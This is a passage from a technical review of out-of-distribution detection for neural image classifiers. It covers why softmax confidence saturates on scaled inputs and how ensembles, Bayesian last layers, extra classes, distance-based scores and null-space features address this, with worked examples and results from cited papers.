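Another approach is to average the predictions of several networks, in the hope that they will disagree about strange inputs. They may come from separate training runs, which makes them an ensemble. Or they may be copies of one network with randomly chosen units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Ulmer and Cinà studied four uncertainty measures for such collections:

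- the largest averaged class probability;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities;
- the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes;
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks.

Their theorem about a single growing coordinate covers all four measures, which settle at fixed values if no network's V has a zero entry.

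The values converge even without this condition. Along any ray, each network's logits are eventually linear in α, so its class probabilities converge, and so does everything computed continuously from them. Ulmer and Cinà instead state that the gradients tend to zero, which can fail when two classes tie. If the two-feature network had the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) in W, then V would have no zeros in the upper-right quadrant. The margin there would be x₂ no matter how large x₁ became, so confidence would still depend on x₂.

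A fixed value does not have to be a confident one. If every network saturates, the averaged probability of a class tends to the share of networks that choose it. With five networks and two classes, the limits are:

| Networks choosing each class | Averaged confidence | Entropy and mutual information | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

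An ensemble can therefore detect a scaled input if its members end up predicting different classes. If they all predict the same class, the ensemble is as confident as a single network. The theorem does not establish how often the members disagree.

Ulmer and Cinà tested uncertainty estimates on a toy problem with two inputs, where the classes form interlocking crescents. With Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information was low around the training points but also along a tube-shaped region with no data. An ordinary ensemble reduced this region, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ, almost removed it. This suggests that diversity helps, but results on two-dimensional data give little evidence about whether networks with thousands of inputs will disagree in the directions that matter.

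### Radial basis functions

Hein and colleagues concluded that nothing short of changing the architecture could remove the limit, and gave an example of a classifier that does not have it. A radial basis function network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the N training inputs xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

The coefficients cₖₗ are learned, and γ sets how quickly the influence of a training input fades with distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σₗ |cⱼₗ − cₖₗ| over all pairs of classes. No exponential in the sum exceeds exp(−γr²), so no margin can exceed A exp(−γr²). Hein and colleagues turn this into a distance bound in Theorem 3.2. With K classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

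r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.5. Coefficients a hundred times larger would raise it only to 3.3, because A appears inside a logarithm.

This guarantee is stronger than one about scaled inputs because it covers every input beyond a known distance from the data, in any direction, including valid images. But the distance is between raw pixels, and a new photograph of a dog can differ from every training photograph in most of its pixels. If γ is large, the network therefore has low confidence on ordinary dogs too. A smaller γ avoids this, but the guarantee then starts farther from the data. Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

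### Training on noise

They also proposed keeping the ReLU network and training it to give low confidence on noise. Half of each training batch was ordinary images and half was noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. The loss on a noise image z was the network's log confidence, maxₖ log pₖ(z), so training pushed the class probabilities towards equality. They called this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

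A network can have low confidence on a sample of noise images but high confidence on images close to them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and trains on that image instead. The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network.

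For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidences in their 2018 experiments were:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.1. CEDA reached it on noise but hardly changed confidence on adversarial noise, while ACET came close to 0.1 on both. Neither noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy. The benefit carried over to house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training, but not to the photographs of CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images much more.

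Neither method changes the architecture, so the ACET networks still always reached 99.9% confidence in the scaling experiment:

| Training data | Median α, ordinary training | Median α, ACET | Share above 95% after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

On MNIST the limit no longer matters in practice. With ten classes, a margin of about 9 gives 99.9% confidence, so a median scaling factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ means the margin typically grows by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of α. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 a scaling factor below 50 is still enough, and on CIFAR-100 the median did not change. The last column shows a clearer gain, since the share for ordinary networks was at least 98.7% on every dataset. ACET thus works well on images near its training noise but gives no guarantee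 about other inputs.

A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on real photographs from outside the training classes. This doesn't remove the limit either. When Rashid and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way on noise multiplied by 10,000, it still accepted all of the noise. Outlier exposure can also make a network less accurate on inputs it should handle. When Li and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on altered images of the same ten classes fell by more than 10%.

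### A Bayesian last layer

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. A Bayesian method averages predictions over the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that doing this for only the last layer is enough to keep confidence away from 1 on scaled inputs.

Their proof is for two classes and a single logit w·φ(x), from which the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) gives the probability of the first class. The weights w have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix C. The logit is then also Gaussian, with mean μ·φ and variance φᵀCφ, and its averaged probability is approximately σ(z), where

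z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀCφ).

On a scaled input, the features eventually grow like αu for some fixed vector u. The numerator of z grows in proportion to α. The variance grows in proportion to α², so the square root also grows in proportion to α, and the two cancel. As a result, z tends to

μ·u / √((π/8) uᵀCu).

The absolute value of this limit is at most ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C, the variance of w in the direction where the posterior is narrowest. The confidence therefore converges to a value below 1, but that value is one half only if μ·u is zero. In any other direction, the confidence would converge to one half only if the variance of the logit grew faster than α².

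In the two-feature network, the difference between the rows of W gives μ = (1, −1). If both weights are independent and have the same standard deviation, the confidence on the ray α(2, 1) is:

| Standard deviation | α = 1 | α = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single network) | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.9992 |
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.671 | 0.671 |

The wide posterior solves the problem but lowers confidence at α = 1. The bound holds for the narrow posterior but is nearly useless. By the same argument as for an ensemble, the exact limit is the share of the posterior's weight vectors that put u in the predicted class. This share is 0.673 for the wide posterior, which is close to the approximation. It is 0.999996 for the narrow one, so the approximate formula makes the narrow posterior look slightly better than it is.

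Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation. It keeps the trained weights as the mean and derives the covariance from the curvature of the loss around them, so it needs no retraining. With two classes and the approximation above, it also leaves every predicted label unchanged, because z is positive exactly when the original logit is.

The method's prior variance sets how large the weights could plausibly be before any data arrive. A larger prior variance lowers confidence on scaled inputs, but also on ordinary ones. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance by rewarding high confidence on held-out data and high entropy on uniform noise, so they had already tuned their detector on unscaled noise when they tested it on scaled noise.

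For the CIFAR-10 pair, confidence on noise multiplied by 100 fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, and the AUROC rose from 0.11 to 0.995. Confidence on the real photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Further tests used more than two classes, for which the paper has no proof, and multiplied the noise by 2,000. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, confidence on the noise fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. With all ten MNIST digits, it stayed at 99.9%, and the AUROC was only 0.10. The paper describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well on scaled noise, but the last-layer version failed on MNIST. A version that takes more computation, with a distribution over the weights of every layer, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST.

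The last-layer Laplace approximation is still in use. Hoffmann and Klein apply it to their Alzheimer's model, with a separate posterior for each patient, and report better predictions for scans taken many years after the patient's earlier ones. The approximation adds one or two seconds of computation per patient. Hoffmann and Klein too tune the prior variance partly on data from outside the training period.

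### More data, narrower posterior

The covariance matrix C also depends on the amount of training data. For two classes, the Laplace approximation gives

C⁻¹ = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ + I/s²,

where the sum runs over the training inputs, pᵢ is the predicted probability for input i, and s² is the prior variance. Each new training input adds to the sum. With n times as much similar data, the variance of the weights shrinks by a factor of about n in the directions that the training features occupy, and the standard deviation by √n. In the two-feature example, a hundred times as much data would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, and the limiting confidence would rise from 0.67 to 0.9992. Raising the prior variance does not prevent this, because it only removes the last term.

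This explains the result of Li and colleagues' (2025) aeroplane, dog and truck experiment, which used last-layer Laplace approximations on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection performance fell towards that of a single network. The method is an odd basis for a detector because it works best when data are scarce. The bound of Kristiadi and colleagues does not prevent this, since it approaches 1 as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

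In a direction where the training features have no component, the sum in the formula adds nothing, so the variance stays at s² no matter how much data there is. An OOD input whose features point that way can still receive low confidence. Contraction is most harmful when an input's features point in the same directions as those of the training data.

### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues proposed a repair for a single trained network, without a distribution over weights. They add a class for OOD inputs and compute its logit from the squares of the features:

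f₍ₖ₊₁₎(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ φᵢ(x)² + b, with every uᵢ positive.

When the features grow in proportion to α, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to α, while the extra logit grows with α². It eventually exceeds all the others, and the probability of the extra class tends to 1. In the two-feature network, with u = (0.1, 0.1) and b = −5, the extra logit on the ray α(2, 1) is 0.5α² − 5. At α = 1 it is −4.5, and the extra class gets a probability of 0.1%. The extra logit overtakes the first class's logit at α = 5.7. At α = 10 it is 45, against 20 for the first class, and the network assigns a probability of almost 1 to the input being OOD.

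The paper's first theorem is that no original class can have a probability that tends to 1, and it holds for any network of this form. The second is that, for a ReLU network, the extra class wins in the limit for almost every input. The proof of the second theorem assumes that the features grow, which the stated conditions do not ensure. In the lower-left quadrant of the two-feature network, the first theorem still holds, but the extra class never wins because both features stay at zero. The extra logit therefore stays at −5, and each original class keeps a probability of almost one half.

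The extra class needs squared features. With an ordinary linear logit, it is another class under Hein and colleagues' theorem, and it may or may not have the highest rate in a given direction. Rashid and colleagues trained networks with this linear logit five times per dataset. On noise multiplied by 10,000, the average FPR95 was 20% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 80% for SVHN, each with a standard error of 20 points. These results are consistent with one run in five accepting all the noise for each CIFAR dataset, four in five doing so for SVHN, and the remaining runs accepting none. With squared features, the FPR95 was 0% on all five datasets, both for scaled noise and for noise shifted far in a random direction.

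The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar images of normal magnitude. The method relies on training the extra class with outliers to detect those, and it used 300,000 miscellaneous images. On realistic test sets, the linear extra class did about as well as the squared one. Li and colleagues found that training with outliers helps only when the test inputs resemble those outliers. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

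Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training data and flags inputs where the mixture's density is low. It too accepted none of the scaled noise on any dataset, without using an extra class or outlier images.

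## Why feature distance grows where confidence saturates

The mixture of Gaussians in Rashid and colleagues' tests rejected all the scaled noise because its density falls towards zero far from the training features. Distance-based scores work on the same principle. A linear final layer cannot turn bounded features into unbounded margins, so whenever scaling an input drives the confidence to 1, it also moves the features away from those of the training data.

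### Three distance scores

The Mahalanobis score needs the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix S that all classes share:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (φᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)(φᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)ᵀ,

where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the mean of the class that training input i belongs to. For a new input, the score is the smallest squared distance to any class mean:

M(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ).

The matrix S⁻¹ divides each squared displacement by the variance of the training features in that direction. A displacement of 2 adds 1 to the score where the variance is 4, and 400 where it is 0.01.

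This weighting can hide OOD inputs when there are many features. Averaged over the training set, every direction adds exactly 1 to the squared distance between an input and its own class mean, so the average for 512 features is 512. If the features are Gaussian, this sum has a standard deviation of about 32, and an OOD input that adds 20 in a few directions does not stand out. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The CIFAR-10 images differed from the CIFAR-100 images mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions made up much of the score without separating the two sets, and the AUROC was 0.75.

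Their relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a second distance. It uses the mean μ₀ and covariance S₀ of all the training features together, regardless of class:

R(x) = M(x) − (φ(x) − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ₀).

In a direction where all class means coincide, the two distances are nearly equal, so subtracting one from the other almost removes that direction's contribution. This subtraction raised the AUROC to 0.81. In a simulation where OOD points differed from in-distribution points in only one of many coordinates, it raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

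Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure distance to individual training inputs instead of class means. They divide each feature vector by its norm, then score a new input by its Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest training vector. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The method needs no covariance matrix and assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. Normalised vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the score cannot grow without limit. The derivation below applies to the same distance without normalisation.

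### The term that softmax cancels

Lee and colleagues justified the Mahalanobis score by a link between Gaussians and softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ and the shared covariance S, and all classes are equally common. The squared distance to a class mean expands to

(φ − μₖ)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − μₖ) = φᵀS⁻¹φ − 2(μₖᵀS⁻¹φ − ½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ).

The bracket is linear in φ, like a logit, with weights S⁻¹μₖ and an offset. The term φᵀS⁻¹φ is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the Gaussian densities into class probabilities, leaving a softmax over the brackets.

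The Mahalanobis score keeps the common term, φᵀS⁻¹φ, and subtracts twice the largest bracket. Far from the data, the score grows because the common term is quadratic and the bracket grows only linearly. Softmax discards the common term, which shows how far away the features are.

Trained networks fit this picture only roughly. Lee and colleagues found that assigning inputs to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but similar accuracy is weak evidence about the shape of the classes. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption. Mukhoti and colleagues note that one Gaussian per class generally cannot give both the best density and the best class probabilities, so they keep the softmax layer for classification and use the density only to detect OOD inputs.

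### Growth along a ray

The growth of the distance does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. Once a scaled input αx has entered its last linear region, its features are

φ(αx) = αUx + c,

with a fixed matrix U and a fixed vector c. The matrix V of the logits is WU, and the margin between classes k and j is α(wₖ − wⱼ)·Ux plus a constant. If Ux = 0, the features stay at c and no margin changes. So the confidence can tend to 1 only if Ux is not zero.

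In that case the features move away from every training feature vector t, because

‖φ(αx) − t‖ ≥ α‖Ux‖ − ‖c − t‖.

The training set is finite, so ‖c − t‖ has a largest value, and beyond some α all the distances increase with α. The distance to the kth nearest neighbour therefore grows linearly for any k. The Mahalanobis score grows quadratically because it is at least the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean divided by the largest eigenvalue of S. Both scores therefore eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

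This growth requires unnormalised features and, for the Mahalanobis score, an invertible S. A unit that outputs 0 on every training image has no variance and makes S singular. Software may then use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions without variance, so an input that moves the features only in those directions would not raise the score. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of S avoids the problem.

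In the two-feature network, suppose that the training features of the two classes fill discs of radius 1 evenly, with centres at (3, 1) and (1, 3). The variance is then ¼ in every direction, so M is four times the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest mean. On the ray α(2, 1):

| α | Features | Confidence | Distance to nearest mean | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.8 |
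| 2 | (4, 2) | 0.88 | 1.4 | 8 | −0.9 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | 0.993 | 8.1 | 260 | 12.4 |
| 10 | (20, 10) | 0.99995 | 19.2 | 1,480 | 105.8 |

The distance first shrinks as the ray passes the disc around (3, 1), reaching 0.45 at α = 1.4, and then grows for good.

Any change in confidence requires a change in the features, but the features can also change while the confidence stays constant. On the diagonal α(1, 1), the confidence stays at 0.5 while the features move away, and at α = 10 they are 11.4 from both means. On the ray α(−2, −1), the features stay at the origin and their distance to the means stays at 3.16, so neither score changes with α. A detector could still reject these inputs, but only because the origin lies outside the discs.

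The relative score needs its own derivation, since it is a difference of two quadratics. Along the ray, its α² term has the coefficient

(Ux)ᵀ(S⁻¹ − S₀⁻¹)Ux.

The covariance S₀ equals S plus the covariance of the class means, so this coefficient is never negative. It is zero exactly when μₖᵀS⁻¹Ux is the same for every class, so that the logits of the Gaussian classifier all rise at the same rate. The terms in α then cancel too, and the score settles at a constant. If the class means differ, the relative score therefore grows quadratically in almost every direction, but not in directions where the Gaussian classifier's confidence does not saturate.

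In the example, the relative score depends only on the margin m = φ₁ − φ₂. For positive m it is (16/9)m² − 8m + 8. On the diagonal, where m = 0, it stays at 8 even as M grows without limit. Softmax confidence also depends only on m, but the relative score rises for unusually large margins as well as for small ones.

The link between margins and distance also holds without any scaling. For two feature vectors φ and t, the difference between their margins is (wₖ − wⱼ)·(φ − t), so

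‖φ − t‖ ≥ |m(φ) − m(t)| / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖.

This argument assumes only that the final layer is linear, so it also applies to GELU networks and transformers, and to ordinary images. If an input has a margin far above any in the training set, its features must be far from all the training features. In the example, no training margin exceeds 3.4, so a margin of 10 guarantees a distance of at least 4.7. The point (20, 10) has this margin, but its true distance to the nearest disc is larger, at 18.2, because most of the movement away from the disc does not change the margin. If a picture of a coat has a margin typical of a digit, the inequality does not guarantee that its features are far from the training features.

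### Which features each detector rejects

Most OOD inputs in practice are not scaled up, so the differences between the scores at ordinary distances matter. Pearce and colleagues define the valid OOD region of a score as the set of feature vectors that it ranks as more uncertain than a chosen share of the training data, such as 95%. The detector catches an OOD input only if its feature vector falls in this region.

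With two classes and opposite weight vectors, softmax confidence is low in a strip around the decision boundary. The strip's edges are parallel to the boundary, and its width depends on how close the training features come to the boundary. With more classes, there is a strip along each boundary, and the low-confidence region is curved where boundaries meet. A density score with Gaussian classes is low everywhere outside a set of ellipsoids, one around each class.

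In the two-feature example, a softmax detector that accepts 95% of the training data rejects inputs with confidence below 0.70, which are those whose features differ by less than 0.86. A distance detector with the same acceptance rate rejects inputs more than 0.97 from both means. On the ray α(2, 1), the softmax detector accepts every α above 0.86, while the distance detector accepts only values between 1.01 and 1.79.

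Feature distance can be large even where confidence is not extreme. The point (8, 6) is 7.1 from the class mean (3, 1), but both have a margin of 2 and therefore a confidence of 0.88. No threshold on softmax confidence can reject this point without also rejecting an input at the class mean. The relative Mahalanobis score has the same problem here because it also depends only on the margin.

Pearce and colleagues observe that inputs in the softmax region are usually also in the density region, but not the other way round. The exceptions lie at the edge of a class, close to the boundary. In the example, a training input at (2.4, 1.6) has a confidence of 0.69 and is only 0.85 from its class mean, so only the softmax detector rejects it.

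The size of the softmax region depends on how the weight vectors of the classes are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three digit classes with the final-layer weights frozen in various arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Evenly spread weight vectors gave an AUROC of 0.99, the same as trainable weights. Three uneven arrangements gave AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74, although every network classified about 99% of the digits correctly. Ordinary training tends to produce an even arrangement, which helps explain why softmax confidence works as well as it does, even though its region is only a set of strips.

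A larger region does not guarantee better detection, because the network may map OOD inputs to the same features as a training class. If it does, no score computed from φ(x) can distinguish them from that class.

Mukhoti and colleagues give another reason not to rely on softmax at ordinary distances, based on differences between trained networks. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.65 on each of two inputs, but the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, is 0.55 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The entropies of the individual networks then average 0.10 on the first input and 0.60 on the second, so at least one network assigns lower entropy to the first, where the ensemble disagrees more. If disagreement is a good guide to unfamiliarity, someone who had trained only that network would rank the less familiar input as the more familiar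 one.

### Movement that leaves the logits unchanged

Changing the features from φ to φ + δ changes the logits by Wδ. If Wδ = 0, the logits and every score computed from them stay the same. The vectors δ that satisfy this form the null space of W, which has at least 502 dimensions in a ResNet-18 with 512 features and 10 classes, and at least 1,048 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

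Suppose the two-feature network had a third feature that the final layer multiplies by zero. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) would then have identical logits, confidence and energy, even though they are 50 apart. If the third feature were always close to 0 in the training set, a distance-based score would clearly separate the two vectors.

Moving the features in a way that adds the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax confidence. In the two-feature network, this means moving along (1, 1), so (3, 1) and (8, 6) have the same confidence. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that in many trained networks this direction affects the logits less than almost any other direction outside the null space. This fits the earlier observation that weight decay shrinks the sum of the rows of W. When the rows sum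 to zero, no movement of the features can add the same nonzero number to every logit.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that moving features in some directions outside the null space can also leave the energy score almost unchanged. A displacement of length d perpendicular to the null space changes the logit vector by at least sd, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of W, and by exactly sd in the worst direction. If s is 0.01, features can move by 10 while the logits move by only 0.1.

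They propose training with a penalty that keeps s large and adding a linear layer that compresses the features before the logits. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, these changes reduced the average FPR95 of one energy-based method from 40.0% to 35.9%. But the extra layer cannot work quite as described. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, which still has at most one independent output per class. The original feature space therefore has at least as many directions that don't affect the logits as before, and any benefit of the layer must come from how it changes training.

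The null space matters for detection only if OOD inputs move features within it. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment that altered images heavily while keeping the change in their features within the null space. The altered images no longer resembled any training image, but the classifier remained highly confident. The experiment deliberately searched for such images, so it doesn't show that they are common.

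Scores that use the null space directly provide evidence from ordinary images. Wang and colleagues tested one that measures the angle between an input's features and the subspace that affects the logits. On an ImageNet classifier with photographs of textures as OOD inputs, it reached an AUROC of 0.955, better than all the logit-based scores they compared. It did less well on photographs of plants and animals. They attribute this to the score not depending on which class the input resembles.

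Zöngür and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They split the features of a ResNet-50 into a part with a strong effect on the logits and a part with little or none, and applied the same score to each part. The score was the average cosine similarity to the most similar training features. It depends only on direction, so growth in the length of the features cannot explain the results:

| Features used | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
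|---|---|---|
| Strong effect on logits | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Little or no effect on logits | 0.68 | 0.93 |

I use "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" as the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues defines them. The part of the features that the classifier hardly uses was the most informative for far-OOD images and the least informative for near-OOD images.

The gradient of the training loss with respect to the features is always a combination of the rows of W, so it has no component in the null space of W. Training therefore never pushes the features directly in those directions. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the null-space components of the features therefore behave like the features of a randomly initialised network, which still carry general information about the image. This can only be approximately true, because the weights of earlier layers affect all features, and W itself changes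 during training.

The result does not hold for every network. In a MobileNetV2, the score based on the little-used part averaged an AUROC of 0.76 over four test sets, compared with 0.85 for the energy score. It worked well on textures (0.96) but poorly on plants and animals (0.70). The weaker average may be partly due to MobileNetV2's much smaller null space, since it has 1,280 features for the same 1,000 classes.

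Training features can vary widely in a direction that has little effect on the logits. In the ResNet-50, the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, overlapped most with the direction of largest variance. The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance, so it gives movement in that direction very little weight. The same mismatch affects scores based on the residual, the part of the features outside the directions of largest variance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the length of the residual as a score that uses information lost when features are converted to logits. When Zöngür and colleagues applied their cosine score to the residual alone, the far-OOD AUROC was 0.72, and it rose to 0.91 when they moved just the direction that doesn't affect softmax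 into the residual.

Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of information. Their score, ViM, is equivalent to

a‖r(x)‖ − log Σ exp(fⱼ(x)),

where r(x) is the residual. The constant a makes the first term equal, on average over the training data, to the largest logit. A large residual counts against an input, and large logits count in its favour.

This combination loses the guarantee for scaled inputs. Both terms grow in proportion to α when the highest logit rate is positive, and the score rises only if the residual term grows faster. In a network without offsets, scaling the input by α multiplies the features and logits by α. An image with a largest logit of 12 and a residual term of 9 has a score of about −3, and multiplying its pixels by 1,000 changes the score to about −3,000. ViM would score the scaled image as more familiar than the original, whereas the Mahalanobis score grows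 with the square of α.

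## Why unfamiliar images often produce smaller features

Most OOD inputs to an image classifier are pictures of ordinary brightness with unusual content. The theorem about scaled inputs does not describe these pictures and places no lower limit on their features, which in many networks are smaller than those of the training images. Smaller features usually mean smaller margins, so the network is often less confident about an unfamiliar picture than about a training image, even though it would become certain if the picture could be scaled up far enough.

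### Drift towards a constant prediction

Suppose that a network had to give the same prediction for every input. Its best choice would be the constant that minimises the average training loss,

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of training input i. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that predictions drift towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant depends on the loss:

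| Loss | What the network predicts | Best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Class probabilities | Share of each class in the training labels |
| Squared error | A number | Average label |
| Gaussian likelihood | A mean and a variance | Mean and variance of the labels |

With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1, the lowest confidence possible. Confidence can be much higher when some classes are more common than others. For example, if 95% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, a network whose output drifts to the best constant prediction will be 95% confident that an unreadable scan is healthy.

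The experiments covered these three losses and eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a small transformer, DistilBERT, for the one text dataset. The shifted test sets included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin lesions photographed in other countries, blurred faces, and product reviews by new customers. The original labels still apply in all of these, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog". The experiments therefore test unfamiliar versions of known classes, whereas most OOD benchmarks use new classes.

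To measure how unusual a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier's average probability for the right answer is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. For all three losses, the model's predictions moved closer to the best constant prediction as this number rose. Shrinking outputs alone cannot explain this, because the variance predicted under the Gaussian loss grew as the test data became more unusual.

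The evidence for transformers is weaker. To strengthen the shift in the review dataset, the researchers kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes even without a shift, so this selection could have caused part of the drift.

The drift can also help a system decide when to abstain. In another test, networks learned to predict the reward for each possible action on a CIFAR-10 image: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As noise increased, the predictions approached these values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained on data where abstaining was never the right answer, did not abstain.

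### How the signal shrinks

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. In the trained networks Kang and colleagues examined, a few directions had large factors, and the features of training inputs lay mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with these directions.

For example, suppose that W multiplies the first feature by 2 and the second by 0.1. The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2.83) both have length 3, but W turns the first into a vector of length 6 and the second into one of length 2.02. Later layers can widen the gap. If an unfamiliar input's length relative to training inputs falls by 20% at each of five layers, it ends at 33% of its starting value.

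Each layer adds offsets that do not depend on the input, so their share of the result grows as the signal shrinks. If the signal Wφ fell to zero at some layer of a plain feed-forward network, the remaining layers would compute the same output for every input.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on a four-layer MNIST network with rotated digits and on a ResNet20 with noisy CIFAR-10 photographs:

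- The average of ‖Wφ‖², relative to its value on unaltered images, fell in the later layers as rotation or noise increased. The drop was larger in deeper layers.
- The share of ‖φ‖² that lay along the strongest directions of the next weight matrix also fell.
- Setting the signal to zero near the end of the network gave an output close to the best constant, both for a cross-entropy network and for a squared-error one.

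A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and other artistic renditions. Smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither also showed these trends.

### What the theory establishes

Kang and colleagues also analyse a two-class ReLU network without offsets,

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x)),

where σ is the ReLU and inputs have length at most 1. Part of the argument is simple. Suppose that the layers after layer j can stretch a vector by a factor of at most C₀. If the network classifies a training input with an output of size γ, the features of that input at layer j must have length at least γ/C₀. Fitting the training data therefore keeps its features from becoming small, and nothing does the same for unfamiliar inputs.

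Earlier results show that gradient descent with very small steps drives such a network towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training input an output of at least 1 in size, with the correct sign. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution. In a deep network, this solution has small weights overall, but the matrices' largest stretching factors must still average at least 1 to produce the required outputs. Much of each matrix's size must therefore be in its strongest direction.

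Theorem 4.1 states that each layer has a one-dimensional subspace that OOD features must occupy for the output to stay large. If the average length of their component in this subspace is at most ε, the average output is at most about

C₀(ε + c^{1/L} √((L + 1)/L)),

for some constant c. But the second term tends to 1 as the number of layers L grows, so the printed bound does not show that the output becomes small. The proof also loses a factor of √2 when it merges its constants. With that factor restored, up to half of a matrix's squared size could lie outside its strongest direction, even in a very deep network. A two-dimensional subspace would fit the proof's own construction better, since it uses two units per added layer, one for positive outputs and one for negative ones.

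The theorem also does not prove that OOD features lie outside the subspace. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, because training never optimises the network on OOD inputs. The evidence that features shrink therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

### Unusual inputs with large features

An unusual input can still align with the directions that the network's weights amplify most. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals at every layer, and their predictions were farther from the best constant prediction. They suggest that searching for a change that increases the loss aligns the features with the weights.

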